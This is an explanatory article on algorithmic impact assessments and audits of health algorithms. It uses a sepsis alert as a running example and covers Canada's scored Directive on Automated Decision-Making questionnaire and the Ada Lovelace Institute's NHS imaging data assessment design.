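# Algorithmic impact assessments and audits in healthcare: what they require and why they have spread slowly

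## What impact assessments and audits are, and why health algorithms need them

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured account of how a system is likely to affect people. Organisations write it mainly before using the system, to help decide whether and how to proceed. An algorithmic audit tests a system, or the process that produced it, against a stated standard and records the evidence. In healthcare, both deal with clinical algorithms, which are the rules, equations and models that inform a patient's care or access to care. Many of these are simple and old. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* includes examples ranging from age cut-offs and risk scores for heart disease to AI models that predict diabetic eye disease.

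Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, supplies American hospitals with a widely used risk model called the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes the model uses data from a patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested that version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At these thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the visits it flagged were false alarms. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the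 University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital cannot safely use another's threshold.

A health algorithm can be a simple equation. Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys work by putting the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, into a formula along with the patient's age and sex. Doctors use the result to set drug doses, refer patients to specialists and decide when someone can join the waiting list for a transplant. The arithmetic is easy to check, but a badly chosen term in the formula would still change the care of many people.

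Insurers use algorithms when deciding what to pay for. nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, projects how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode physicians' decisions (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The health news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected days. UnitedHealth calls the tool "a guide" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents; the allegations were still unproven at that point. Much of the dispute is about how staff used the projections, which examining the software alone would not show.

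Ordinary product testing can miss many of the ways health algorithms fail. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) points out that a drug is the same compound for every patient, whereas a machine-learning model responds to small variations in its input, some of which have nothing to do with disease. For example, a model might learn to recognise skin cancer from the marks that surgeons draw on the skin, and then fail on photographs without them. A model with good overall accuracy can also do badly for one group of patients, and the average won't show it.

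### How an assessment differs from an audit

People use both terms loosely. A law that calls for an "audit" may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by outsiders, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), which the British research institute produced with the charity DataKind UK, found four practices behind the two names: narrow tests for bias, full inspections for compliance, assessments of risk before a system is in use, and evaluations of its effects afterwards. The usual differences are these:

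| | Impact assessment | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Mainly before use, with later revisions | Usually once a working tool exists, often after deployment |
| Question | Whom could the tool affect, and how? | Does the tool, or the process behind it, meet a given standard? |
| Evidence | Plans, earlier studies, the views of staff and patients | Test results, records, documents, interviews |
| Who does it | Usually the developer or the deployer | The responsible organisation, its customer or contractor, or an independent outsider |
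| Decision | Proceed, change the plan, add safeguards or stop | Accept the tool, or require repairs, disclosure or withdrawal |

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish audits from impact assessments largely by their outcomes. In their view, an effective external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on, while an impact assessment produces an open-ended list of risks. Suppose a hospital worries that a sepsis alert will miss patients who speak little English. An impact assessment would record this concern and a plan to address it. Before an audit, someone has to turn the concern into a testable condition, for instance that the alert's sensitivity in that group is no more than five percentage points below the hospital's average.

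This distinction is less clear in medical practice. The audit that Liu and colleagues propose includes a systematic analysis of how a tool could fail, which they value more for guiding critical thinking than for deciding whether the tool is acceptable. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw a different distinction. They reserve "audit" for checks on results, mostly after deployment, and use "assurance" for work that also covers how people designed, built and ran the system.

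Auditors also differ in how independent they are of the tool's developer. In a first-party audit, the organisation responsible for the system checks its own work. A customer or contractor carries out a second-party audit, as when a hospital tests software it has bought. An independent outsider carries out a third-party audit. Insiders can see the data and code but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders tend to avoid that conflict but lack access. Sources disagree on how independent a third party must be. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) limits the term to organisations that have no contract with the developer. Lam and colleagues would also accept an auditor paid by the audited company, as financial auditors are, provided that strict safeguards apply.

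### Where the two ideas came from

The best-known origin of impact assessment is environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the human environment. Supporters say the resulting statements have made agencies more alert to environmental values and informed the public, though they have not ended environmental damage. Similar assessments later spread to privacy, data protection and human rights. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing software, and in April 2018 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, proposed a wider scheme for automated decision systems in public agencies.

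Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) set out the AI Now plan in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. An agency would assess its own systems for bias and other harms, tell the public about each system before acquiring it, and invite comments. Telling the public early mattered because an agency that has not yet signed a contract can still negotiate or walk away. Outside researchers would get access to keep testing the system while it was in use, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. Reisman and colleagues wanted the process to cover gifts as well as purchases. Palantir, for example, had given its analytics software to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made the software less visible to the city council.

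This scheme relied on citizens being able to demand openness from their government. Private hospitals, insurers and software companies do not normally hold public comment periods on what they buy or build, so the scheme would need changes to work in healthcare. The Ada Lovelace Institute later adapted the idea for developers seeking patient scans from England's National Health Service (NHS).

Auditing has two origins. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against its records and accounting standards, so that investors who cannot inspect the books can rely on them. Social scientists used the word for a different method, sending out identical job applications under different names to measure discrimination. Computer scientists then applied this second method to software. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested facial-analysis services from Microsoft,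 IBM and Face++ on photographs and found that they misclassified darker-skinned women most often. A repeat test a year later found that the companies had released new versions and that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

That audit needed only photographs and a public interface, not access to anyone's code. An outsider testing a sepsis alert the same way would need confidential patient records and, in most cases, the hospital's cooperation.

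### One sepsis alert, six checks

Suppose a company has built a new sepsis alert that a hospital wants to use. Where the law treats the alert as a medical device, the company must first satisfy a regulator with evidence that it is safe and performs as claimed for its intended use, meaning the condition and patients the company has named. In Britain, the product then receives a risk class and a conformity mark, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022). The regulator assesses the product in general and does not check whether this particular hospital has enough nurses to respond to the alarms.

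A privacy impact assessment is narrower. The hospital's data protection staff record which patient data the alert uses, the legal basis for using them, and how the hospital protects them. The assessment does not check how well the alert detects sepsis, so an alert that handles data lawfully may still miss half the cases on the wards. European data protection law requires such an assessment for high-risk uses of personal data but does not require anyone to publish the result.

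For the AIA, doctors, nurses and patients consider who the alert could help or harm. The alert will miss sepsis in some patients, others will receive antibiotics they do not need, and nurses will leave one bedside to answer a false alarm at another. The group may advise the hospital to start in a single department, to add staff first, or not to buy the alert.

The hospital can then audit the alert by running it with the scores hidden from staff and comparing those scores with what happened to the patients. Testing a tool on the deployer's own patients is called local validation. One common measure is the chance that a model scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not; guessing would give 0.5. Published results for the first Epic model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. For the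 second version, Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. An auditor would also want to know which patients such figures exclude. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

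Clinical trials can test whether patients do better when a tool is used, which accuracy alone does not show. Researchers might switch the alert on in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths there with deaths in other wards. Even an accurate alert might not reduce deaths if doctors had already noticed the same patients or if they ignored it. Trials could also measure whether a tool widens or narrows inequality, but Zink, Morriss and colleagues (2023), in *Building Equitable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, found little work of this kind. They suggest that cost, practical difficulty and poor access to data explain the gap.

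Routine monitoring lasts as long as the alert is in use. The hospital's own team counts alarms and missed cases and watches for changes in accuracy as patients and practices change. A worrying trend may prompt a new audit. A systematic review of tools used in emergency departments, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, recommends recomputing accuracy for each patient group at set intervals, with a named person responsible. It also recommends setting a minimum accuracy for every group before deployment. None of the studies in the review had done so.

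### How a tool can treat patient groups unequally

An equity assessment is the part of an impact assessment or audit that examines whether an algorithm serves some patient groups worse than others. The World Health Organization defines health equity as the absence of differences between groups that are unfair or that could be prevented or corrected. Auditors need a definition to test against, but *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* (Efird, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 166 articles and found a formal definition of health equity in only 22.

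Unrepresentative data are the most familiar cause of unequal performance. Some large collections of skin images come mainly from fair-skinned people in the United States, Europe and Australia. Zink and colleagues describe research in which models trained on these collections did worse on darker skin, and adding images of darker skin improved the results. A tool trained on a balanced collection can still perform poorly if all the images come from dermatologists' offices but the tool is used by smartphone users who have never seen a specialist.

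A model's label is the outcome developers train it to predict. The label is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want to know. Label bias occurs when the proxy relates to the true target differently in different groups, and more data will not fix it. For example, some insurers have used the cost of care as a proxy for illness, which understates the needs of people who have trouble getting care.

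Sometimes developers choose the right target, but the records measure it less accurately for some patients than for others. An insurance claim shows diabetes only if the patient saw a doctor and the doctor entered the code, so people with less access to care look healthier than they are. Zink and colleagues connect this to a study of chest X-ray models, which wrongly cleared women, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than other patients. A model's inputs can have the same problem. Family history, often used in cancer risk scores, is recorded less reliably for Black patients than for white patients. An auditor who checks a model against the same faulty records may miss these errors.

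Even accurate predictions can fail to help some patients if follow-up is unequal, and tests of the model alone would not reveal this. Clinics in Thailand tried an AI tool that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. When the tool failed, they referred patients to a hospital, which some could not easily reach. Staff may also trust alerts about some patients more than others. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* therefore recommends tracking how often clinicians accept or override alerts for each patient group.

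### Who is involved

The developer builds the tool and can change it. The deployer, which may be a hospital, clinic or insurer, uses it on patients. A deployer usually cannot alter a model it bought, but it controls much of the setting, including which patients the tool covers, who sees the output and what they do next. Liu and colleagues therefore want developers and users to share responsibility for audits and to report errors to one another. Some hospitals build their own models and fill both roles.

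In Britain, one agency oversees medical devices and another personal data, while ethics committees review research in the NHS. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that these committees examine research methods but do not evaluate the wider effects on society. Independent auditors have less clearly defined roles. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialist law firms among those who already scrutinise algorithms from outside.

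Health algorithms affect patients, who seldom have a formal role in assessing or auditing them. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* found that patients thought the health system or their own clinician should determine whether an algorithm was safe to use, while developers and clinicians mostly preferred shared responsibility. Most patients were concerned about who would help them if a prediction turned out to be wrong or caused distress. Asked whether they would take part in oversight, patients were interested but unsure.

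## How an algorithmic impact assessment works, step by step

An impact assessment has roughly ten steps, from the event that triggers it to the date when someone has to repeat it. England's NHS, the European Union and the international standard ISO/IEC 42005 each arrange the work differently, and teams often return to an earlier step when they learn something new. A hospital considering a new sepsis alert, for example, starts with a purchase proposal and ends with a written decision, with conditions that someone can check later.

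*Assembling Accountability* (2021), written by Moss, Watkins and colleagues for the American research institute Data & Society, is one of the fullest accounts of what an algorithmic impact assessment needs. They compared five older kinds of assessment, which cover city budgets, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy, and found ten components in all five: a source of legitimacy (usually a law), an accountable organisation and a "forum" that can judge it, a triggering event, a time frame, public access, public consultation, a method, assessors, a definition of impacts, and redress for people harmed. None of the algorithmic assessment schemes they examined dealt adequately with all ten.

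### From the trigger to the list of people affected

An assessment starts with a trigger, an event that obliges someone to begin it. In American environmental law, federal funding for a project can be enough. A company may also start voluntarily, as Nike did with a human rights assessment after allegations of child labour in its supply chain. For a hospital, the natural trigger is a request to buy or build a tool. This step should produce a named person in charge, a deadline, and a rule that nobody signs the contract before the assessment. Exemptions are a common weakness, and Data & Society expects organisations to reshape their projects to qualify for them. Timing is another weakness, since privacy assessments can begin so close to launch that it may be too late to change the design. A hospital that assesses only purchases would miss a sepsis alert that arrives in a routine update to software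 it already owns.

During scoping, the team starts from the proposed use and decides which version of the tool, which wards and which decisions to examine, and which alternatives to compare. When Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming in 2014, its consultants compared the full plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The hospital could likewise compare the alert with a paper checklist and with its current practice. If the scope covers only the software, it leaves out the nurses who must answer the alarms. If the team sets the scope too early, it may assess a tool that changes before anyone uses it.

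Next, the team describes what data the system takes in, what it predicts, what staff see and what they should do in response. The team gets this information from the developer's documents, the hospital's IT department and the people who will use the tool. The description should be plain enough for a ward nurse to correct. This step fails when the developer withholds details as trade secrets, or when the team copies the sales literature instead of describing how the tool is used. If several companies supply parts of the system, the team also has to establish who is responsible for each part.

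From this description, the team lists the people the tool affects and how it affects them. Hospital records and complaints help identify these people but omit anyone who never reached the hospital. Clinicians and patient groups may know of others. If the list omits a group, nobody will rate the harms to that group later in the assessment.

### Rating the harms

The team then estimates how severe, likely and reversible each harm would be, and how many people it would affect. It uses these estimates to rank the harms by priority.

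Data & Society makes its main argument about this step. It distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, the measures institutions choose to represent those harms. If hiring software has different error rates for men and women, the difference is an impact, while the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job. Someone has to decide what to measure, and the choice depends partly on who will have to answer for the results. The institute therefore wants assessors to identify harms before choosing measures.

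An impact assessment can reduce people's concerns to a single measure. In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to allow a new development. In a budget assessment, consultants expressed the development's possible effects on schools, street safety and jobs as effects on the city's budget. This let the council compare very different things, but a resident's concern counted only as far as the problem would cost the city money.

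The hospital faces a similar choice with its sepsis alert. A team that measures missed cases will tend to favour a lower threshold, which produces more alarms, while a team that measures interruptions per nursing shift will tend to favour a higher one. Neither measure is wrong, but a team of only managers might choose differently from one that included nurses and former patients.

The harms to rate include those a system can cause when it works exactly as intended, a problem Data & Society calls the "specification dilemma", as well as those caused by errors. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it fails, but even when it works, it can discourage people from joining a lawful protest. Similarly, an insurer's tool could accurately predict the average length of rehabilitation and still hurt patients if the insurer stopped paying on the predicted day.

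### From mitigation to reassessment

For each serious harm, the team writes down a safeguard, the person responsible for it and a date. Even a plan that looks thorough can achieve little if it lists policies and training sessions but includes no test of whether they reduce the harm.

Consulting patients is useful throughout the assessment because they can add harms to the list as well as comment on the remedies. The team needs to give them a draft they can understand, and should record their objections and what it changed in response. Consultation becomes a formality when the rules require it but give it no purpose beyond notifying people, a problem Data & Society found in privacy and data protection assessments.

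Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how the institute has also tried consultation itself. In San José, California, companies in a city pilot used street images to train software to recognise potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and lived-in vehicles, which could be people's homes. The pilot caused a public outcry. The city's digital privacy office was already working with the institute on an assessment that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Many residents had raised concerns that bore on whether the city should be looking for tents at all, a question that testing the software's accuracy could not answer.

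A person or body with the power to refuse then has to decide whether to proceed. Data & Society uses the sociologist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an "actor" must explain its conduct to a "forum" that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. In Wyoming, the actor was the oil company and the forum was the federal Bureau of Land Management, which could withhold the permit. Many proposals for algorithmic assessments put both roles in the same organisation, as when a hospital committee reviews the hospital's own purchase. The institute accepts that voluntary commitments can have important effects, but does not count them as accountability. An outside forum can also fail if it has no power to demand changes.

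Publishing an assessment lets outsiders compare what an organisation promised with what it did. Organisations have good reasons to withhold some material, such as protecting patients' privacy and the security of the system. But where publication is optional, as it is for data protection assessments, an organisation can hold back any assessment that makes it look bad. Even a published report can be almost useless to the public if it is long and full of technical and legal language.

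Finally, the team sets a date for repeating the assessment and lists events that would bring it forward, such as a new version of the model or a decision to use it in children's wards. The first ratings are forecasts and may prove too high or too low. This step is easily neglected, just as cities seldom look at a budget assessment again after approving the project.

### Canada's compulsory questionnaire

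Canada's federal government has turned many of these steps into a scored form. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments, sets the rules in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department must complete an assessment and publish the results before it starts using any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, meaning a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive covers simple statistical models as well as machine learning, but not systems still in testing.

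Most Canadian healthcare falls outside these rules. The provinces are responsible for most hospital care, and *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI regulation, notes that the directive does not generally bind provincial governments or private companies. A Toronto hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alert without filling in the form, while a federal department would have to complete it for an algorithm that helps decide on veterans' disability benefits.

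The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score, and answers to the mitigation questions add up to a mitigation score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
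| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Reducing risk (data quality, procedural fairness, privacy) | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

In the project questions, the department explains why it wants to automate and says whether the system will affect disadvantaged groups. The next three areas cover who built the system, whether it can produce explanations for its outputs, whether it keeps learning during use, and what decision it supports. Under impact, the department rates possible effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, and considers how long they would last. The data questions cover personal information, security, and measures to reduce bias and ensure accuracy.

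These weights are a judgement about what matters. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by comparing its significance with that of the others. Using personal data adds to the score, and questions about data can contribute up to 55 points, slightly more than all the effects in the impact area combined. A different government could weight the same questions differently and rank the same systems in another order.

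Not knowing an answer can also lower the score because, under the instructions, departments must then choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On the risk questions, however, a department that had never looked into how its system affects disabled people could get a lower risk score than one that had looked and found a problem.

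The department's score as a percentage of 169 places the system in one of four levels, which determine its duties. The Secretariat has amended the directive since 2023, but the main duties in the 2023 text show how the levels work:

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; usually brief and reversible | None | The system | None | None |
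| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and possibly hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human | Documentation and completed courses | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; often irreversible | At least two experts | A human | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

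The department must also explain more at higher levels. At lower levels, it publishes a general explanation of common results, while at higher levels it must give an individual explanation to each person it refuses a benefit. At every level, its duties include consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision.

The peer reviewers may be academics, government experts, researchers from non-governmental organisations or contractors. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. In its guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on the review where possible.

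Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the second version. Since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2023, they must also publish the findings of any peer review before launch. A significant change to the system requires a new assessment, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

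### How safeguards can lower the level

Suppose a department wants to automate some disability benefit decisions. Its answers give a raw score of 54% of the maximum, or about 91 of the 169 points, which puts the system in level III. If the mitigation score is less than 80% of its own maximum, that result stands. If it is 80% or more, the scoring rule takes 15% off the raw score:

54% × (1 − 0.15) = 45.9%

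The system is now in level II, although the algorithm and the people whose benefits depend on it have not changed. Under the 2023 duties, a human no longer has to make the final decision, and the department's most senior official no longer has to approve the system.

The cut-off is 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction, while one more point would earn it the full deduction. A department could reach the cut-off without consulting anyone, because the other safeguards are worth 67 points. Consultation is now worth 10 of the 77 points, up from 2 of 46 in an earlier version of the tool.

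The deduction changes a system's level only when the raw score is not far above a boundary. A system drops from level III to level II if its raw score is between 51% and about 58%, and from level IV to level III if it is between 76% and 88%. A system at 65% stays in level III however many safeguards the department reports. The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, but it is the same whichever risks those safeguards address. Strong privacy protection could therefore help lower the level of a system whose main danger is wrongly refusing people money.

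Departments score themselves and can see the result as they go. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several templates, observed that the Canadian form, unlike the others, scores closed questions in real time. Departments could use an older version of the online questionnaire as many times as they needed. This helps a conscientious team find out early which safeguards are missing, but it would also help a team that wanted to avoid level III duties find answers that lower its score.

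The same score determines how much outside scrutiny the system gets, and a level I system needs no peer review. Departments must provide evidence for their answers on request, and outsiders can read the published form. These checks make false answers riskier, but they work only if someone asks for the evidence or knows enough about the system to spot a false one.

### What departments have published

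Departments were slow to comply. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment existed, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported 18 in April 2024. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported 22 as of August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

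The government uses far more AI than this. CTV News reported that researchers had found 303 automated tools. The government's first public AI register, launched on November 28, 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). But many of these systems do not need an assessment, because they play no part in decisions about people. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use. This figure does not show how many assessments are missing, because a tool that only officials use may still help them decide someone's case. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa recommended that the register link to the available assessments. She wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are supposed to be made available by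 departments on the government's open data portal "(and some are)".

Health-related assessments on the Government of Canada's portal include a 2022 assessment of a veterans' mental health benefit and one for recognising proof of vaccination in the ArriveCAN travel app. In January 2024, Veterans Affairs published another, for automation that supports disability benefit decisions. The mental health benefit is the closest to clinical care because it pays for treatment. None of the three assessments covers a tool that doctors use to diagnose or treat patients, so Canada's experience offers little direct evidence about assessing tools like the sepsis alert.

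A department can publish a long assessment and still commit to very little. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage work on employment insurance claims is 20 pages long. The model has a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, with no deduction, and is in level I. The entry is "None" for peer review, public notice and Gender-based Analysis Plus, a Canadian method for examining how a policy affects people according to characteristics such as sex, age, disability and income.

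Assessments at higher levels can also omit harms that matter to the people affected. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined the immigration department's assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. They compared the assessment and the peer review by Canada's National Research Council with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects. Applicants could not tell how the department had judged their cases, so they compared outcomes and guessed. Long waits also harmed them in ways the assessment did not adequately capture.

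The study cannot show how common these experiences are, because people who discuss their visas on Reddit may be unusually frustrated or unusually well informed. Even so, the department could easily have asked applicants about waiting, but a questionnaire made up mostly of fixed answers gave it little reason to. Patients waiting for an insurer to approve treatment could suffer if an assessment also failed to ask them about waiting.

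### Is it box-ticking?

Critics say that such forms encourage organisations to satisfy the procedure without examining the system seriously. Data & Society explains that this can happen when a law requires organisations to demonstrate compliance but lets them choose how, and the regulator leaves them to define an adequate assessment. They can then settle for a superficial checklist. In the Research Money article, the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey raised concerns that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the Canadian tool's score leaves room for interpretation. Das, Tessono and colleagues warn of a "performative compliance exercise", although they are writing about the AI register, which describes systems without assessing their risks in advance.

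A compulsory public form can be useful even when it is crude. An immigration lawyer quoted in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute article considers the published assessments the main public source of information about the government's systems. Once a department has published its answers, outsiders can hold it to them. Filling in the form can also bring together lawyers, programmers and other specialists who would otherwise work separately, and the World Privacy Forum reported that assessments improve when these specialists prepare them together.

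This reply is convincing about disclosure. In the visa study, Das and colleagues could criticise the immigration department's account of its system because the department had to publish one. It is harder to show that the form leads to better systems. One lawyer's experience is not enough to establish that, and a count of published assessments does not show whether departments changed their plans because of them.

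Canadian officials have tried to strengthen enforcement. In late 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official approve each assessment, that departments submit compliance reports, and that the Secretariat publish an annual summary of those reports. The 2023 directive required departments only to review and update their assessments, but the current instructions require departments to approve them. According to *SCITUS*, departments had until June 24, 2026 to bring existing systems into compliance.

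Hospitals and software companies can also use the questionnaire, since the government offers it under an open licence. They would have a ready-made list of questions but would not have to publish their answers. A hospital that kept its completed form private would lose the benefit best supported by the Canadian evidence.

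## The NHS design for assessing projects that seek patient data

Canada's questionnaire binds government departments, whereas England's NHS planned an assessment for companies and university researchers, who had no legal duty to complete one but wanted patients' scans held by the NHS. In February 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute published the first known detailed proposal for using an algorithmic impact assessment to control access to health data. Developers would have to assess the effects of their project before getting images from a planned national database.

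The database, to be called the National Medical Imaging Platform, would hold chest X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from across the NHS. The idea came from the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, which the NHS had created during the pandemic to help developers build AI tools for patients with severe COVID-19. *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development* (Karpathakis, Pencheon and Cushnan, 2024) describes three planned parts: a system for collecting images nationally, a secure environment where developers could build and test models, and an "app store" of finished tools for hospitals. The NHS AI Lab, a national programme to speed up the safe use of AI in healthcare, was in charge of the plan.

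The government's health department gave the institute £66,000 to design the assessment. The institute reviewed earlier research, studied NHS documents about the two databases and interviewed 20 people, including clinicians, NHS staff and developers who might apply for images. The start-ups and research labs were enthusiastic about an impact assessment but unsure what kinds of impact to consider. One interviewee said many of the existing forms were "written in language I don't understand". The interviews influenced the design but could not show that it worked, because nobody had used it yet.

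### Using data as a lever

Data & Society had argued that an assessment needs a source of legitimacy, usually a law. Britain had no law requiring algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), so the Ada Lovelace Institute relied on a data access committee instead. The NHS already used such committees to decide who could work with some of its datasets. For the COVID-19 chest database, the committee considered a project's scientific merit, feasibility and likely benefit to patients. The new committee would also judge an AIA, and could refuse or later withdraw access to the images.

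The institute expected applications from researchers, from companies training a new product and from companies testing an existing one. All of them would go through the same seven steps:

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reflexive exercise | Developer's team | Fills in a template on whom the project could affect and how |
| 2. Application filtering | Access committee | Turns away incomplete or careless applications |
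| 3. Participatory workshop | Patients and members of the public | Discuss the project and add effects the team missed |
| 4. Synthesis | Developer's team | Revises the template in response |
| 5. Data access decision | Access committee | Grants or refuses the images |
| 6. Publication | NHS AI Lab | Puts the assessment online |
| 7. Iteration | Developer's team | Updates the assessment after two years or a major change |

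### The developer's first draft

Suppose a company wants chest CT scans to train software that flags possible early lung cancer. The first step of the assessment is called "reflexive" because the team must examine its own assumptions. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), a user guide for applicants, the team would spend two to three hours together on the template, and a notetaker would spend another hour or two writing up the answers.

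The template has four sections. In the first, the team describes the project's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and the people it affects, as specifically as possible. The second covers common ethical concerns, including privacy, surveillance, discrimination, misuse and the loss of staff skills. In the third, the team describes the best and worst cases, and what the best case would require, such as a reliable internet connection or training for nurses. The worst case has two versions. In one, the software works as intended but still causes harm. The lung software, for example, might flag so many harmless growths that patients wait longer for follow-up scans. In the other, the software fails, as it might on images from an older scanner.

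In the last section, the team lists the possible harms, judges how important, urgent, difficult to fix and difficult to detect each one would be, and plans how to reduce it. Judging difficulty of detection is especially useful in medicine because a missed cancer may go unnoticed for a long time, while the next scan usually reveals a false alarm.

Unlike the Canadian form, the template does not produce a score. The institute left out risk levels partly because medical device rules already require developers to classify their products by risk. Without a score, a team can't adjust its answers to get into a lower category, but the committee has no common measure for comparing applications.

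An administrator would then check the template for missing answers, and committee members with no conflict of interest would decide whether the application could proceed. They would look for complete answers in plain language and reject any project that posed an unacceptable risk to patients or clinicians. The AI Lab worried about the number of applications and suggested workshops only for those with the highest priority. The institute objected that the committee would have to guess which projects were riskiest before patients had discussed them, and would probably choose those with familiar risks. It recommended a workshop for every project allowed to proceed, at least until the committee had more experience.

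### The patients' workshop

In an early version of the design, developers ran the workshops. Small organisations then told the Ada Lovelace Institute in interviews that it was hard to recruit patients. One interviewee asked, "Why would they want to talk to us?" A company that reported on its own workshop could also play down the criticism. The institute therefore changed the design so that the AI Lab would run all the workshops.

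The Lab would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 people who varied in age, ethnic background, income, health and access to care. The panel would not have to be statistically representative of the country. After a two-hour introduction to AI and the assessment process, 8 to 12 of the panellists would attend each three-hour workshop.

The developers would explain their project in plain English for 20 minutes and answer questions for another 20. The panellists would then spend up to an hour listing who might benefit or suffer, while the developers listened and spoke only if the facilitator needed a fact from them. An independent expert on technology and society, and ideally a clinician, would help the panellists explore the possible effects. Next, the panellists would group the effects into themes and vote on which were the most serious, urgent and difficult to deal with. At the end of the workshop,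 the developers could ask the panellists questions.

An NHS rapporteur would write a separate account of the discussion, which the panellists would check before it went to the committee. This is one of the design's best safeguards, because the committee would not have to rely on the developer's version of what patients said. The safeguards around the facilitator are weaker, because the facilitator would have to be impartial but could be a researcher employed by the applicant. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's reasons for taking the workshops away from developers.

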